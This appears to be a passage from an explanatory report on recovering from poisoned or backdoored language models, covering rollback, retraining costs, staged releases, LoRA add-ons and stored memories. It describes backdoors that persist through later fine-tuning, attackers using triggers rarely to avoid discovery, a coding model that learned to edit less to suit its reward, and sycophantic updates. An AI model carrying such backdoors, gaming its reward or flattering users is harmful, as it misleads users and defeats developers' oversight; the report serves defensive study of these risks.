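The example assumes that the developer can reuse the old training data, which is doubtful for a model that learns from users' reactions. Cursor tries to train each version of Composer only, or almost only, on reactions to that version's output. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, data from other versions would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. In the example, all the reactions collected over the 12 weeks are to poisoned versions, not to version 39, so the developer might have to collect new ones, which could take weeks.

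When users can see a fault, continuing to train the model may take less work than going back to an earlier version. Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward, which stabilised its behaviour. This approach is less promising for a backdoor, since the reward can correct the behaviour only if the trigger appears in users' work.

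### Testing again, and disrupting users again

An old version has already passed its tests, but the prompts and tools around it may have changed since. Anthropic adjusts these for each model before a release because every model behaves a little differently. Even one badly chosen instruction can lower performance. When Anthropic tested its instruction to keep answers short on a broader set of evaluations, the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped 3% on one of them. A developer who restores a 12-week-old model must either restore the old prompts and tools too or test the old model with the new ones.

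The tests also change. After the April rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, but it had originally released the restored version without them.

A repaired version needs the full set of tests, since a modest update can make a model worse in unintended ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on the company's health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, Infobae reports. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Going back one version would have reduced errors, but going back two would have increased them, so the choice of which version to restore depends on more than the fault that prompted the rollback.

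A sudden change of model also disrupts the work of users who have built around it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back a week later after paying subscribers complained, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI retira de ChatGPT los modelos GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini* (2026). The Independent reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their workflows. A rollback removes a newer model rather than an older one, but just as abruptly. A company that has spent 12 weeks fitting its prompts to the latest version would have to refit them to version 39, then again to the repaired version.

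### When there is no date to go back to

The 12-week example ends with a discovery, but a backdoor may never be discovered. If the chance of discovery were 2% a week, a backdoor would have a 35% chance of going undiscovered for a year (0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35). The attacker can lower the weekly chance by using the trigger rarely.

A developer who discovers the behaviour may still not know when the poison arrived, because a search through saved versions can end at the wrong update. A cautious developer therefore goes back further and loses more updates. If the poison could have entered anywhere between versions 20 and 40, the latest safe version is 19, and going back to it discards 33 updates.

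If the pretraining data is poisoned, the developer has almost no clean training to go back to. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the first would appear on average after 1/251 of training, or 0.4%, so a checkpoint from before that point would hardly be trained. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of the documents, too few for a working backdoor. It might pass a test for the backdoor, but it would not meet the strong standard, and the developer would still have to repeat the other 60% of pretraining and all of post-training.

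### How much computing a repair takes

Restoring a saved version of a model takes almost no computation. Redoing the training that the rollback discarded takes much more, and how much depends on the stage at which the model was poisoned.

Recounting a filter's training window of 10,000 messages, with about 300 different words in each, takes about 3 million additions. Training a language model takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, 2 to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about 4 to calculate the gradients. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2 × 10²² operations, nearly 7 quadrillion times as many as the recount.

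The table converts operations into money by assuming that a specialised processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. The fine-tuning row assumes 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The last row assumes a model with 32 billion active weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token.

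| Repair | Operations | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recounting 10,000 messages | 3 × 10⁶ | None needed | Practically nothing |
| Fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 33 minutes | About $2 |
| Pretraining the same model | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 hours | About $42,000 |
| Pretraining with 32 billion active weights | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 million hours | About $6 million |

These are rough figures for one successful run. They leave out staff, data, failed runs and tests, and real training may use the processors less efficiently, but the gaps between the rows are so wide that this hardly affects the comparison. Repeating a small fine-tuning stage is cheap even for a language model. Retraining is expensive mainly when it involves repeating pretraining or a long run of reinforcement learning.

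Repeating frequent updates can also take a lot of computing. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users for each new version. If a model with 32 billion active weights trained on 5 billion tokens per version, each version would take about 10²¹ operations. A new version every five hours would add up to about 400 versions in 12 weeks, and repeating them all would take nearly 20 times as much computing as pretraining the 13-billion-weight model.

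### Copies that a rollback does not reach

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. A developer who has published a model's weights can take down the file, but everyone who downloaded it still has a copy. Some of those people will have built products on it, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. If a model like Kimi K2.5 turned out to contain a backdoor, its developer could go back to an earlier version, but that would not change products already built on the downloaded copies.

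Post-training by the second company offers only partial protection. In tests where the attacker had no access to the second company's training data, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked every time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively, and reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. When they first used a method called PersistBD to help the backdoor withstand later training, the attack on the 7-billion-weight model still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The second company needs to be told about the backdoor and then carry out its own repair.

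A behaviour can also spread when other models are trained on a model's answers, as probably happened with the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI removed the reward behind the habit and filtered out training data with creature words, but too late for GPT-5.5. Retiring an earlier model would not have changed the data already in use. A backdoor should spread less easily this way, because most of a model's answers contain neither the trigger nor the planted response.

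A rollback also leaves stored memories in place. ChatGPT draws on users' past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*, and these are separate from the weights. If a poisoned model tells a user that a software package is safe, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the user's project, the clean model may read the note after the rollback and recommend the package again. OpenAI found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its account of the April rollback does not mention checking memories saved while the withdrawn update was live.

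### Saved versions and staged releases

The simplest precaution is to keep old checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.04 trillion weights takes up about 2.1 terabytes. A developer who releases a version every five hours makes 1,752 versions a year, or roughly 3,600 terabytes. Keeping every version from the last two weeks and one per week from before that cuts the total to about 240 terabytes, but rolling back more than two weeks may then lose up to an extra week of updates. Files for resuming training are several times larger, because common training algorithms such as AdamW store two more numbers for each weight.

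A version that is still in service can take over faster than one in storage. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it kept GPT-5.3 available to paying users for another three months, Quartz reported. OpenAI did this for users who preferred the old model, but the overlap also means a tested model is still running if someone finds a serious fault in the new one.

In a staged release, the developer gives the update to a small share of users first. This does little good unless the developer can detect the fault during the trial. If the developer in the 12-week example had given version 40 to 1% of users for the first week, the backdoor would have caused 8 harmful responses that week instead of 800. But if nobody had noticed and the full release had followed, the total by week 12 would still have been about 8,800, compared with 9,600 without staging.

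OpenAI first tested its April update on a small group of users. They seemed to like it, so the company released it despite expert testers' doubts. OpenAI now plans to let such behavioural concerns block a release, even when the metrics look good. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that could make its models less capable. A developer who updates every few hours has less time for such trials, because nearly five versions would come out during even a one-day trial.

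### Updates that come apart

A developer can also store an update separately from the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns two smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, then B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The developer can undo the update by no longer adding BA, which restores W exactly.

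Removing a poisoned add-on is close to subtracting a message from a spam filter's word counts, but unlike that subtraction, it works cleanly only for the latest update. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and a poisoned add-on raises it by 0.6. The next add-on trains with the first one in place and adds 0.4, because its task needs a value of 2. If the developer then removes the poisoned add-on, the weight falls to 1.4. Without the poison, the later add-on would have added 1 and reached 2.

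The developer can avoid this dependence by training each add-on on its own, starting from the same original weights. Removing one then leaves the others as they would have been without it. However, add-ons that work well alone may work badly together, as the changes to GPT-4o apparently did.

Separate add-ons are most useful when each serves a different group of users. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though Jackson and colleagues do not say how it would build them. If each organisation had its own add-on, trained only on its own users' reactions, poison from one organisation would affect only its own add-on, and Cursor could delete that add-on without affecting anyone else.

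Information outside the weights is easier still to remove. If an assistant looks up facts in a collection of documents, the operator can delete a poisoned document. Users of ChatGPT can delete or correct stored memories and delete chats they don't want the model to use. They can also see some of the memories and chats behind a personalised answer, which helps them find the one responsible. But documents mostly supply facts, so developers still train the weights to make a model better at programming or using tools. If they train on chats that contain a false memory, deleting the memory afterwards does not remove its influence on the weights.

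### Starting each update from the base model

Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which OpenAI describes as starting from a pretrained base model. If the base model stays the same, poisoned data in one update does not affect the next update through the weights. The same is true of a neural spam filter that is trained from the same starting network each time.

This would also shorten the repair in the 12-week example. The developer could run the latest post-training once without the poisoned data, instead of repeating 13 updates in sequence. If that took five days and testing took another week, users would spend 12 days instead of 20 with version 39, and about 1.1 million additional tasks would fail instead of 1.9 million. Cursor's method appears to work differently, since each cycle adjusts the weights of the current version.

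Poison can return even after the attacker's examples are deleted, because OpenAI fine-tunes on example answers written "by humans or existing models". If a poisoned version wrote some of those answers, they would remain in the training data.

If the base itself contains the backdoor, the developer has to find another base model or pay for pretraining again.
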